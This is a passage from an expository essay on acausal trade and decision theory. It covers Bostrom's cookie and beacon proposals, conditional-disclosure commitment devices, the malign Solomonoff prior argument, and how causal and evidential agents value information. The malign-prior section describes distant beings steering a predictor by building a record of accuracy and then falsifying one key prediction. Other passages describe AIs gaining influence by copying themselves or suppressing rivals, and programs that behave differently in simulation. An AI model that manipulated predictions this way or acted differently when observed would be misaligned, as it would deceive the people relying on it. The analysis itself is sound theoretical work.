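The commenter who raised the selection problem also inferred that our actions would generally matter less in an entertainment simulation. If traders already have too many exciting histories, they will offer less to learn how another one turns out, and the outcome is less likely to change what they do. A trader who buys an old recording also owes its inhabitants nothing because, unlike Matolcsi's simulators, the trader has not offered them a reward.

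## Information and goods supplied on purpose

A trader who buys an old recording of a simulation pays for a copy, which the owner could have refused to hand over. Nobody owes anything for the simulation itself, because the entertainer who ran it would have done so anyway. Agents in different universes can't hand copies to each other, so a trader can reward a distant agent only for making something exist that otherwise wouldn't.

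In the copy dilemma, an agent can give up 1 in the hope of getting 10. Suppose the other agent produces the benefit 90% of the time anyway, as a by-product of whatever it is doing. Even if the two agents' choices are perfectly linked, giving raises the chance of the benefit only from 0.9 to 1. Giving is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and refusing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent has no reason to give.

When there are many suppliers, a trader may also have to reward those who make the goods only as a by-product, which leaves less to offer the others. Suppose 1,000 distant suppliers can each make something worth 10 to a trader, and 900 of them will make it anyway. If the trader can't tell which 900, it has to reward all 1,000 suppliers to get the extra 100 goods. The extra goods are worth 1,000 in total, so the trader can offer each supplier at most 1. If the other 100 suppliers each need at least 2,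 they won't accept the trade.

For this reason, Bostrom wants his cookie to be something that superintelligences are unlikely to make as a side effect of other work. When g is 0.1 in his formula, an AI would give up at most one galaxy in 11 to have every alien AI make a cookie instead of none. If 90% of alien AIs would have made one anyway, it would give up at most one galaxy in 110.

Bostrom would also accept a cookie that arises as a side effect, provided that a superintelligence can easily avoid making it. A supplier makes a difference if it would delete the file without a deal but keeps it because of one. But it is then asking for something in return for not deleting the file. A trader might do better to ignore suppliers with this policy, since if no supplier adopted it, the trader would get most of its cookies without giving anything in return.

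A similar problem arises if many AIs want cookies of various types. Alien AIs may make our AI's type for another buyer, and our AI can then enjoy those cookies without giving anything in return. Bostrom suggests an exclusivity clause, under which a cookie counts only if an alien AI built it specifically to trade with ours. He would test this by asking whether there is one more cookie of our AI's type than there would have been if our AI had wanted a different type. Under this clause, two identical cookies can differ in value because they were made for different purposes, so our AI must know both what an alien AI makes and why.

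### Queries, beacons and predictable minds

Before he thought of the cookie, Bostrom had considered other ways for an AI to take guidance from alien AIs. In the original version, the guidance was a by-product: our AI would copy the structures that it believed alien superintelligences build for themselves. It would often have to approximate these structures, so it would need a measure of similarity. To us, a large human is more like a small human than like a cylinder of the same size and mass, but by a crude physical measure, the large human would be more like the cylinder.

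In another version, our AI finds alien superintelligences in its own model of the world and predicts what program each would want our AI to run if given a description of it. Our AI then acts on these predictions, without anyone sending a message. An alien AI that wished us well could specify a program that carries out what humans would want on reflection, a task that might be far beyond our own programmers. It could also design the program to take local circumstances into account. Bostrom suggests that if many alien AIs gave different answers, our AI could run their programs in separate compartments and let them negotiate a joint proposal.

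The programmers would still have to specify how our AI recognises a superintelligence in its world model, how it asks its question, and what "would answer" means for an agent that never receives the question. The alien AI does nothing for us in this version, so we owe it nothing in return. Our AI follows the answer only because its programmers gave it that goal.

A beacon is a distinctive structure that an alien AI builds because it predicts that AIs like ours will look for such structures in their models of the world. Programmers might find it easier to specify a search for beacons than a hypothetical conversation. But the alien AI has to build its beacon without knowing exactly who will look for it, so it may be unable to include instructions that help particular people on Earth.

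An agent can also make its own behaviour easy to predict. One LessWrong scenario involves 100 universes with deterministic laws and early histories that a planet-sized computer elsewhere could simulate. Their inhabitants can eventually build a hypercomputer, a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can. They can then see what everyone else does, but outsiders can't simulate the hypercomputer to find out how they will use it. If the inhabitants want to trade, they can put a simple AI in charge of the hypercomputer so that outsiders can prove how the AI will behave.

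In the scenario, one species values diplomatic rituals and wants embassies in other universes. An outsider builds an embassy, and the species uses its hypercomputer to create infinitely many happy humans. The outsider gives a 20% chance that such universes exist and make up 20% of the multiverse. One of the hundred contains this species, and happy humans account for 20% of what the outsider values. The expected gain is therefore about

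0.2 × 0.2 × 1/100 × 0.2 = 0.00008

of everything the outsider cares about, so the embassy must take up very little of its resources. The person who had asked for an example wondered what each side could offer that the other couldn't make for itself. An embassy abroad has to be abroad, and only the hypercomputer can run infinitely many lives, but both answers depend heavily on how the scenario is set up.

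Predictability can make an otherwise bad trade worthwhile. With the copy dilemma's payoffs, an outsider who thinks there is a 5% chance that the species reciprocates won't give, but an outsider who can prove that it reciprocates will give. The species has to make it provable that it rewards only those who give. If outsiders could prove that it would create happy humans regardless, they would have no reason to build the embassy.

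### Competing for influence

Bostrom worries that alien AIs would waste resources on beacons. Suppose ten of them compete for 1,000 of our AI's galaxies, and each gets a share in proportion to what it spends on its beacon. If each chooses the best amount given what the others spend, each will spend the equivalent of 90 galaxies to win 100, for a total of 900. They would divide the galaxies the same way if each spent a hundredth as much. They might therefore keep their beacons small if they expected their choices to match, but they would not if they reasoned independently.

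Superintelligences could also compete by copying themselves. If our AI gives each one equal weight, one of the ten can make 90 copies of itself and raise its share from 10% to 91%, which gives the others a reason to do the same. Bostrom fears that this competition could consume everything our AI had to offer.

Bostrom's filter for independent origin, which ignores any superintelligence that another one helped create, removes the reason to copy. An alien AI could still increase its share by preventing others from arising. If it stopped five of its nine rivals, its share would rise from a tenth to a fifth. Distance would usually make this impossible, but even a small probability of success could distort an AI's behaviour. Our own AI might have a similar motive to prevent AIs that wouldn't make cookies from arising. Bostrom therefore suggests that our AI should also ignore any AI whose existence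 it could have affected, though this slightly increases the risk that none will qualify.

The filter doesn't stop an independent AI from building a larger beacon than its rivals. To prevent that, our AI would have to give each independent AI the same weight regardless of how many resources it used.

Bostrom also considers filters for friendliness. For example, programmers who thought that AIs based on emulated brains were more likely to be kind could try to count only those. Bostrom explains that a cookie based on human DNA would not work as a filter for AIs with origins like ours, even though an AI created by a species like ours could find the recipe in its own ancestry. In a small universe, probably nobody else has our DNA. In a universe large enough to contain others who do, so many species would use their own DNA as a recipe that an alien AI could satisfy someone by making almost any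 genome.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

An agent may be willing to reveal something only to a partner that promises not to misuse it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows what such an arrangement could achieve, using the example of two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 proposes a division of some territory, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who came to assess its army would discover which.

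The countries might fight because country 1 doesn't know how strong country 2 is. Suppose the territory is worth 1, war costs each country 0.1, and country 2 wins 80% of the time if it is strong and 20% if it is weak. A strong country 2 will accept any share of at least 0.7, and a weak one any share of at least 0.1. If country 1 thinks there is only a 10% chance that country 2 is strong, it does best to offer 0.1, even though a strong country 2 would reject this and fight. Offering 0.1 gives country 1 an average of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.3 if it offers 0.7.

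A strong country 2 could avoid the war by letting the inspectors in, but then country 1 would learn where to attack. Suppose attacking the weak point raises country 1's payoff by 0.1 and lowers country 2's by 0.3, while attacking the wrong place lowers country 1's by 0.2. Country 1 wouldn't attack if it had to guess, but it would after an inspection. A strong country 2 would then get 0.4 instead of the 0.7 it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

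DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a device that can read the other players' devices before it discloses or does anything. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device commits country 1 to an agreed division and to not attacking. Country 1's device does so only if country 2's device discloses the truth. They could agree to give country 2 0.8 if it is strong and 0.1 if it is weak. If country 2 is strong, each country gets 0.1 more than it would from war. Country 1's average rises from 0.82 to 0.83.

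A weak country 2 would gain by claiming to be strong, because it would collect 0.8, so its word isn't enough. Earlier work on such devices allowed no verification, so it could support only agreements in which nobody gains by lying. DiGiovanni and Clifton remove this restriction and prove that the players can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure while the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without making someone else worse off. If there are several players, those who punish a cheat share their information with one another but not with the cheat.

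The devices in the proof cooperate only with devices that match the agreed set exactly. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a program that simulates the other programs. With a small probability ε it discloses and cooperates unconditionally, and otherwise it checks whether the others disclose and cooperate with it. The unconditional cases stop the programs from simulating one another forever, but a cheating program can exploit them. If ε is 1%, it gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. The programs must also be unable to detect whether they are running in a simulation, or one could cooperate there and defect in reality.

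Agents in different universes could meet few of the model's assumptions:

- **Common beliefs.** The players start from the same probabilities about one another. Distant agents might reason their way to similar ones, but the two groups in one of Treutlein's examples each believed they were the majority.
- **Readable devices.** Distant agents could read one another's devices only through simulation or proof. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that having to reveal strategies or source code may be impractical even for agents in contact.
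- **A shared random signal.** Players on one planet could watch the same natural source of randomness. Agents in separate universes share mathematical facts, such as the digits of pi, but an agent that has already calculated the digits can plan around them.
- **Punishment.** A distant agent can punish a cheat by not making what the cheat wants, although it can't do anything worse than that unless it can harm something the cheat cares about.

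The condition on disclosure is the hardest to reproduce. Country 2 can keep inspectors out until it sees a commitment, but a distant agent can't prevent others from simulating it. If a simulation reveals the agent's weak point, the simulator learns it without promising anything, and if it doesn't, the agent has no other way to show it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton address a milder version of this problem, in which an agent that shares its source code may also reveal its secrets. They suggest placing copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's code. The box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device refused to disclose. This wouldn't help agents in different universes, because whoever ran the simulation would control the box.

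Neighbours who trade simulation records could use such a box, though. With it, a program could inspect the records before a sale and release them only if the buyer was committed to paying.

### True statements that steer

Verification prevents lying, but a supplier can still choose which truths to reveal. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example with a cautious player who judges each move by the worst result it could lead to. Without a commitment from the other player, the cautious player moves right, and the other player gets a utility of 2. If the other player first truthfully commits to how it would respond to a move left, this rules out the worst result on the left. The cautious player then moves left, and the other player gets 3.

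Steering isn't always harmful, since the cautious player may gain too. But the other player chose what to reveal based on its effect, and would not have revealed a commitment that led to a worse result for itself. A trader who receives deliberately supplied information must therefore consider why the supplier chose that information over something else.

Suppliers can suffer from this suspicion as well. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, then privately runs others and reveals only the results it likes. Suppose the sender could gain by doing this after its best public experiment, and the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many private experiments the sender can run. The sender then does worse than it would if it could commit to running none. A distant agent that wanted to persuade simulators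 of its good intentions might therefore gain by making it obvious that it couldn't fake them.

### The malign prior

A supplier whose predictions have always been right is especially well placed to steer a receiver that trusts it for that reason. In a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, would be vulnerable to this kind of steering. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument with examples.

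The Solomonoff prior assigns a probability to every string of 0s and 1s. Each program that prints a string without needing any input gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. A string's probability is the total weight of the programs that print it. Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs fit, a 20-bit program that prints 0 next and a 23-bit program that prints 1 next. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9. No computer can calculate the full prior, but theorists use it as an ideal of learning from evidence.

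The Solomonoff prior ignores a program's running time, so a short program that simulates a whole universe can have more weight than a longer one that finishes in a second. Some simple universes might produce intelligent beings, who could work out that someone elsewhere was making decisions with the Solomonoff prior. They could also guess which part of their own universe a short program would read as its output. If they wrote accurate predictions of that person's data there, the program would keep its weight as the data came in. They could then change the prediction at an important decision to get the outcome they wanted. The beings work out this plan themselves, so the program's author need not intend it and it adds nothing to the program's length.

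A program that predicts the data honestly must describe our universe and where in it the data come from. The steering program must describe the other universe and the place where the beings write. It must then also pick out our data from everything the beings might imitate. The beings save some bits at this last step, because they imitate only data that feed into decisions worth steering. The steering program outweighs the honest one if

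bits to describe their universe and output < bits they save by ignoring everything else.

Xu estimates the left side using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. The rules, a starting pattern that could lead to intelligent life and a way of reading the output might take about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, although Xu allows anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes. For the right side, Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits the beings, and that one decision in a thousand matters. Ignoring the other universes and decisions saves only 30 to 40 bits. With the 128-bit estimate, the honest program would therefore have at least 2⁸⁸ times the weight of the steering one.

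Xu also guesses that the observations leading up to such a decision contain at least a megabyte of information. If knowing what sort of decision they were looking for saved the beings even a thousandth of that, the saving would be 8,000 bits, as much as the largest estimate for their universe. The argument therefore depends on a saving that is extremely hard to estimate.

One reviewer of Xu's post replied that enough data would solve the problem. If a computable process generates the data, predictions from the Solomonoff prior eventually become as good as those of any computable method, so programs that keep making mistakes lose their influence. This guarantee fails when the predictions affect the data, as they do when someone acts on them. Another commenter answered that the beings could also wait for an important decision on which the user would get no feedback in time, when one false prediction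 would be enough.

Another objection is that the beings couldn't carry out the plan. Nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, points out that beings inside a program can't compute the Solomonoff prior or simulate anyone using it. They could simulate someone using a practical approximation, but that method would favour fast programs, and theirs would be very slow because it has to run an entire universe. The beings could therefore influence only the exact prior, and they couldn't predict its use.

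A commenter replied that one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom the government will trust without building a copy of it. The beings might likewise reason about the user instead of simulating it. Another commenter thought that "the hypothetical is confused", because everything depends on how the user got access to an uncomputable prior or what kind of approximation it has. This reply seems the strongest, since an approximation could favour speed enough to exclude the beings or could easily include them.

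Beings in different universes might want different decisions, so their efforts could cancel out. Xu answers that the simplest universe with interested beings might dominate, because a universe's weight falls so quickly with the length of its description. If a hundred universes had equal weight, the beings in each could try to steer only 1% of decisions, and they might agree on this through acausal trade.

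It is also unclear whether a user who believed the beings would be making a mistake. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) partly moves away from an earlier view that if the prior correctly gives a high chance that we are in a simulation, we should believe it, so it isn't under attack. A commenter on Wyeth's post treats the problem as one of decision theory, arguing that the beings gain nothing by trying to steer a user whose policy is never to do what they want. Xu adds that if everyone refused to use the prior for important decisions, nobody would have a reason to manipulate it. A user can also make manipulation harder by choosing the version of the prior at random, for instance from precise historical details that would be difficult to simulate.

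Christiano suggested that a desperate humanity might even invite this influence by using the prior to choose a goal for the whole future. Like Bostrom's query, this would give control to unknown minds elsewhere. Xu thinks the resulting goal would probably represent some simulated universe's values, and perhaps give human values a share if acausal trade works.

### By-products and deliberate supply compared

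| | By-product | Deliberately supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Depends on the producer's own purpose, so a trader may have to search for what it needs | Aimed at a kind of agent, but only as well as the supplier can predict that agent |
| Selection | Follows some other interest, such as entertainment, and a trader that knows the rule can often correct for it | Follows the effect on the receiver, and, as Dai and colleagues found, suspicion of this can hurt the supplier too |
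| Room for deceit | Small while nobody has the trader in mind, larger once an owner wants to sell | Large, because even true statements can steer and a long record of accuracy may be part of the plan |
| Whether a trader owes payment | Not for making it, though an owner can charge for a copy | Only if a deal covers it and the supplier wouldn't have made it otherwise |

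## Why causal and evidential agents pay for different information

A CDT agent would pay nothing for most of the information priced so far. The value of learning about a partner depended on p, the probability that it reciprocates. A CDT agent can't cause anything in another universe, so it sets p to 0, and learning how a partner there reasons is worth nothing to it.

News from far away can still be useful to a CDT agent that cares about what exists there. Oesterheld gives the example of an agent that wants at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere. Suppose the agent values this at 10, finding a proof would take effort worth 1, and there is a 5% chance that nobody else has found one. Working on a proof is worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, so the agent doesn't start. If it could find out whether a proof exists elsewhere, it would work only when nobody else had succeeded,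 for an average gain of 0.05 × (10 − 1) = 0.45. Learning what distant mathematicians have proved is therefore worth up to 0.45 to the agent, but learning how they make decisions is worth nothing. A CDT agent that values every extra happy life equally would gain nothing from news about happy lives elsewhere, because the news wouldn't change what it should do at home.

### How a causal agent can trade

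In the discussion of *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, Davidson says that even CDT allows trade based on simulation. Suppose a partner runs one exact simulation of an agent and gives the original agent 10 if the simulated one pays 1. The agent doesn't know which of the two it is. If it is the simulated one, paying causes the partner to give 10 to the original, and the payment uses no real resources. If it is the original, the partner has already decided, so paying just loses 1. Let s be the agent's probability that it is in the simulation. If it cares about the original's winnings either way, paying is worth

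10s − (1 − s),

which is positive when s is more than 1/11. With s at ½, paying is worth 4.5.

This agent would pay to learn whether its partner rewards those who pay. If there is a 50% chance that it does, paying without knowing is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 = 2. If the agent knew, it would pay only when there was a reward and gain 2.25 on average, so the answer is worth 0.25. The agent would also like to know whether it is the original, but it can't find out by testing if the simulation is faithful, because any test would give the same result in the original and the simulation.

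The partner also needs a reason to hand over the 10. If it follows CDT and knows it is not in a simulation, it has no reason to, because the simulated agent has already chosen. Two CDT agents can therefore trade in this way only if each thinks it might be in the other's simulation. Each would want to know what the other simulates and rewards, but wouldn't care whether they reason alike.

### Who can influence whom

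An EDT agent does care whether it and its partner reason alike. Even so, the strength of its influence on its partner's choices can be the wrong thing for it to investigate, as Finnveden shows in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*

Finnveden writes d(B|A) for agent A's estimate of its influence on agent B. If x and y are A's options and x′ is B's equivalent of x, then

d(B|A) = P(B does x′ | A does x) − P(B does x′ | A does y),

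where the probabilities are A's. This is the acausal influence from the copy dilemma. B's estimate of its own influence on A is d(A|B), which may be different.

The analysis assumes "no prediction", which means that A's choice can be evidence about B's choice and the results B observes from it, but not about anything else B observes. This rules out trades in which B forecasts what A will do and responds to the forecast. Finnveden also assumes that the agents' choices correlate only because the agents might be following similar algorithms.

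A variant of the copy dilemma shows how influence can be one-sided. Alice, Bob and Carol stand in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before deciding, each hears whether that person paid, except that one of them, picked at random, goes first and hears a made-up report. Alice probably already knows what the person on her right did, so her choice gives her little further evidence about it. But her choice is good evidence about what the person on her left will do, since that person will hear what she did and is the only one who can send her money. She therefore has a reason to pay the person on her right, even though she can hardly influence them. The example breaks the "no prediction" assumption, but it shows that influence can be one-sided without anyone making a mistake.

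Finnveden's main example makes the same assumption. Each of the three can now pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob has the same influence on Carol, and Carol on Alice. None has any influence in the other direction.

If Alice sends money to Bob, whom she can influence, Bob's equivalent choice is to send money to Carol, which does nothing for Alice. If she instead sends it to Carol, who can influence her, Bob's equivalent choice is to send money to Alice. Her expected gain from paying Carol is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. In general, an agent should help those who can influence it, if the chain of influence eventually leads back to it. Finnveden thinks an infinitely long chain might also work.

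### The button worth pressing

Finnveden then lets the agents investigate. Alice's influence on Bob is really either 1 or 0, with equal probability, and any of the three can pay $0.10 to press a button that reveals which. Two more buttons do the same for Bob's influence on Carol and Carol's influence on Alice. The three answers are independent, and everyone chooses a complete policy before pressing any button.

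Alice pays Carol only because of her influence on Bob, but checking first whether that influence is real halves her expected gain, even before she pays for the button. If she pays only when it is real, her average payment falls from $1 to $0.50. But Bob's equivalent policy is to pay Alice only when his influence on Carol is real. Alice then receives money through her influence only if both influences are real, which has a probability of ¼, so her expected winnings fall from $1.50 to $0.75. Her expected gain therefore falls from $0.50 to $0.25.

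Alice does better by checking Carol's influence on her. Her average payment is again $0.50, but Bob's equivalent policy is now to pay Alice only when her influence on him is real. This costs her nothing, because when she has no influence on Bob, her choice doesn't affect what he sends. Her expected winnings stay at $1.50, so after paying for the button she gains $1.50 − $0.50 − $0.10 = $0.90.

The last row of this table extends the calculation to an agent that makes both checks:

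| When Alice pays Carol | Average payment | Expected winnings | Buttons | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
| If Alice can influence Bob | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| If Carol can influence Alice | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| If both are true | $0.25 | $0.75 | $0.20 | $0.30 |

The earlier formula gives the right value for the information here but doesn't show who needs it. With p = 0.5, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, knowledge of Alice's influence on Bob is worth $0.50, which matches the increase in her gain in the third row before subtracting the price of the button. But Bob has to check that influence. Alice gives herself evidence that he will by checking Carol's influence on her.

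Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and is still puzzled by it. A comparison with a market makes it a little less strange. If Alice can influence Bob, she cares more about what he does, much as a customer might care more about what a particular shop sells. A seller wants to know who values its goods most. Finding out how much one values other people's goods also helps those goods reach the right buyers, but the buyers can do that research themselves. Apart from that, the research only shifts bargaining power, which brings no gain on average and is a loss for anyone who dislikes risk.

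The buttons could stand for ordinary research into which algorithm an agent uses, or for philosophical progress if Alice already knows both algorithms but isn't sure what follows about their correlation. Finnveden warns that this second kind of uncertainty is much harder to represent with probabilities.

### What a successor should investigate

So far, the agents have committed themselves to a policy in advance. An agent could also commit to a policy by building a successor to act on its behalf, but it wouldn't want the successor to trade based on the successor's own correlations.

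Suppose Alice and Bob each build a successor to play the copy dilemma for them, where each player can pay $1 and receives $10 if the other pays. Each can build either a machine that always refuses or an updateless agent that acts on its builder's original beliefs. Alice is almost certain that two updateless successors would act alike, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will build one. Her updateless successor would pay, because its expected gain from paying is 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. But Alice believes that her choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what his successor will do. She therefore expects that a successor that pays would just lose her $1, so she builds the machine that refuses.

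Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent would want its successor to help those who could influence the agent when it chose the successor. The successor should keep investigating who they were and update whom it helps. But it must not use the agent's choice as evidence, because once that choice is taken as given, nothing others do can make it more or less likely. The successor would then always calculate their influence as 0, and nobody would help anybody.

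Other evidence doesn't have this effect. Let x and y now be Carol's options, x′ Alice's equivalent of x, and e a possible finding. With all the probabilities Carol's,

Σ P(e) × [P(x′ | x, e) − P(x′ | y, e)] = P(x′ | x) − P(x′ | y).

The left side is the average influence after the investigation and the right side is the influence before it. They are equal because, by the "no prediction" assumption, Carol's choice gives no evidence about e, so P(e | x) and P(e | y) both equal P(e). An investigation may raise Carol's influence from 0.5 to 1 or lower it to 0, but can't lower it on average.

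An ordinary EDT agent that can't bind its future self has less use for such information. Tomorrow's Alice will help those who can influence her tomorrow, regardless of who could influence her today. Today's Alice has a reason to press a button to learn about Carol's influence if the answer applies to both days. Tomorrow's Alice will ignore an answer that applies only to today, and an answer that applies only to tomorrow will lead her to help someone whom today's Alice has no reason to help. Finnveden adds that the people with influence could differ between the two days, as long as they share the same values.

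### When influence is mutual

The puzzle disappears if two agents have the same influence on each other, because learning one agent's influence also reveals the other's. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. A test will show whether their influence on each other is 0.5, which makes paying worth $0.50, or 0.1, which makes it worth −$0.70. If both results are equally likely, paying without testing is worth −$0.10, so neither would pay. Paying only if the result is 0.5 is worth $0.25, so each would spend up to that much on the test. If the probability of that result is 90%, they would pay even without the test, which is then worth only $0.07. A trader can therefore use the ordinary formula when it knows that the influence is equal.

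Alice and Bob don't have to agree on how likely a good result is. If Alice gives it a 10% chance and Bob 50%, the test is worth $0.05 to her and $0.25 to him, so both will use it if it costs less than $0.05. They can also bet on their disagreement. Suppose Alice still pays after a good result but Bob pays after a bad one, and they treat these as equivalent policies. Bob's expected gain is still $0.25, since he thinks the results equally likely, while Alice's rises to 0.9 × 0.1 × $3 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.17. Finnveden suspects that such a bet requires the agents to have started from different probabilities, because if they had only seen different evidence, learning that they disagree should lead them to agree.

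### Disagreements that evidence may not settle

Martín Soto, who has written about acausal trade on LessWrong, doubts that evidence will always bring two traders to agree about a correlation. They can settle a disagreement about a digit of pi by calculating it. But d(B|A) compares what B does if A pays with what B does if A refuses, and A will do only one of these, so nothing can show what B would have done in the other case. Two agents could therefore become equally good at mathematics and physics and still have very different estimates of their influence.

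In one of Soto's examples, Alice and Bob know each other's source code but can't predict exactly what it will do. Alice considers making a commitment to encourage cooperation, but decides against it because some patterns in Bob's code make her think he would react badly. Bob thinks he would have reciprocated. Because Alice never makes the commitment, they never cooperate or find out who was right, and they could repeat this mistake forever.

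Even if Alice and Bob could talk, it might not help. Alice might tell Bob that she will cooperate if he says a particular word. Bob then knows that her program produces this sentence, but he still has to judge what the program would do if he said the word. Alice could sometimes cooperate at random to see what happens, but random choices can disrupt cooperation that was working, and distant agents couldn't observe the results.

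This limits what a test like Finnveden's can do. If Alice thinks a certain result means their influence is 0.5 and Bob thinks the same result means 0.1, Alice will pay and Bob won't. More tests won't help if Alice and Bob interpret those results differently too.

Soto proposes a way for two agents to settle such disagreements when they are deciding together whether to do something for a third. For example, two human researchers might consider making a few paperclips in the hope that a distant paperclip-maximising AI will make some humans happy. One thinks that making the paperclips would raise the chance of this from 0.3 to 0.9, and the other thinks it would make almost no difference. Soto would rather they compare the rules of thumb behind their estimates than average the estimates. They can test these rules on many other mathematical questions whose answers they can check, and then give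 more weight to the rules that did best.

Soto describes this in terms of logical inductors, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market. Each rule of thumb is a trader in the market, and traders that bet well gain influence. Two agents could each pick out their own most successful traders and combine their bets. A more thorough method, which takes much more computation, is to put all the traders from both agents into one market and run it again on everything either agent has learned. This tests the traders against one another, since some may have succeeded only against weak competition.

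Both methods assume that rules that predict checkable facts well will also estimate influence well. Soto accepts that this is a matter of trust and that there is probably no deeper standard. The agents must also avoid learning what the third agent does, because their choice would then give them no further evidence about it. Two agents in separate universes would each have to imagine the other's rules and combine them with their own, and they might imagine them differently. Soto still expects very capable minds to find similar rules useful, and estimates about a 20% chance that this problem prevents superintelligences from coordinating, assuming that coordination is all they want.

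### Paying to learn the right decision theory

An agent may also be unsure whether to follow CDT or EDT. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruistic agent in this position should usually act as EDT recommends, even if it thinks CDT is much more likely to be right.

The main example is a version of Newcomb's problem. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor forecast that the agent would take only box B, and otherwise it is empty. Under EDT, taking only box B saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both saves one more life than taking only box B, whatever box B contains.

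The agent can then hedge by weighting each theory's difference by how likely it thinks that theory is to be right. If it gives EDT a 1% chance, taking box B alone scores 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088, and taking both boxes scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. So it takes both, unless the stakes for EDT are at least 11.25 times as high.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that similar agents elsewhere could make hedging favour box B. If choosing only box B raises the probability that another agent in the same situation does so by 1 percentage point, this adds 0.088 lives to the difference under EDT. With 1,025 such agents, the total difference is about 99 lives, which is enough for hedging to favour box B. Under CDT, the difference is still one life, because the agent doesn't cause the others to do anything. MacAskill and colleagues think 1,025 is a conservative number, given how many people might live in the future.

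One of their arguments for hedging concerns the value of information. Suppose a book arrives from the distant future with a convincing proof of the correct decision theory, and reading it costs $5. Refusing to buy it seems reckless when lives are at stake. But the book wouldn't change the choice of an agent that follows EDT, which would take only box B, or one that follows CDT, which would take both boxes. Only an agent that takes its uncertainty about decision theory into account has a reason to buy it.

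The same weighting determines how much the book is worth. If each theory has a 50% chance of being right and there are no correlated agents, the agent takes only box B. The book changes that choice only if it supports CDT, in which case the agent saves one more life, so the book is worth half a life. Adding correlated agents raises the stakes for EDT and strengthens the case for taking only box B, but the book is never worth more than one life to an agent that would take only box B anyway.

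MacAskill and colleagues leave several problems open. If an agent should hedge between decision theories, it presumably also has to consider how likely hedging is to be right, and so on without end. The wager also requires a common scale for the two theories, which MacAskill and colleagues provide by giving both theories the same values and letting them disagree only about probabilities. In an infinite universe, both choices may lead to infinitely many saved lives. The wager still works if the agent compares the choices by counting lives in larger and larger regions around itself. But this method can rank one world above another that contains the same people with the same welfare, just because the people are in different places.

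A critic on a forum would give EDT no credence because of a problem called XOR blackmail. A reliable predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner will pay. A homeowner who follows EDT pays after receiving the letter, because paying is evidence that there are no termites, although it doesn't get rid of any. Another participant replied that if one bad answer ruled out a theory, there might be no theories left. Rejecting EDT also doesn't avoid the wager, which MacAskill and colleagues say applies equally well to an agent that is unsure whether to follow CDT or functional decision theory. Functional decision theory treats an agent's choice as settling what every copy of its reasoning does, and an agent that follows it doesn't pay the blackmailer.

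### Evil twins

The wager depends on what the correlated agents want. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, an agent choosing boxes of money for charity has an evil twin who makes the same choice and gives half as much to a cause that cancels out the good. This halves the stakes for EDT. With enough evil twins, EDT would recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues say it would be a striking coincidence if good and evil influences exactly balanced, so the stakes for EDT should be high in one direction or the other.

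A LessWrong contributor objected that an agent can't use the correlation without knowing its direction. Suppose the choices of a million agents have the small correlation above, and either good twins or evil twins make up 60% of them. The surplus of 200,000 agents is then worth 200,000 × 0.088 = 17,600 lives, for or against taking only box B. If both cases are equally likely, the expected effect is 0. If good twins have a 51% chance of being the majority, it is 352 lives in favour, and if they have a 49% chance, it is 352 against. Slight evidence about which twins are the majority is therefore enough to decide the wager, but an equally slight error could reverse the result.

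Research into which twins are more common is less valuable than it looks because, as the same contributor noticed, it changes which agents are correlated. At 51%, an agent that knew the answer would apparently gain an average of 0.51 × 17,600 = 8,976 lives instead of 352. But if the good twins find that they are the majority, the evil twins find that they are the minority. The two groups then have different evidence, so their choices may no longer correlate. Each agent's remaining twins share its values and its result, so it should take only box B whatever it finds, and the research can't produce the apparent gain.

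Oesterheld, who helped write the paper, answered that good twins are probably more common. Evolution may favour some of the same values in many places, and the way a mind makes decisions may be linked to what it values. He also suggested that an agent's own existence is evidence that agents like it are common. A commenter replied that the method of updating that works best with EDT doesn't support this, and that evolution would probably make minds agree that happiness is better than suffering but not agree on what colour to paint a room.

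A strong link between values and decisions would help the wager but hurt acausal trade, because Treutlein's condition implies that an agent would have hardly anyone to compromise with. DiGiovanni, who thinks such a link is plausible, doubts that ECL should guide humans and early AIs, and probably doubts it for advanced superintelligences too. An agent could then have good reason to act on EDT in Newcomb's problem and still have nothing to gain from learning what strangers want.

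### How sure a trader has to be
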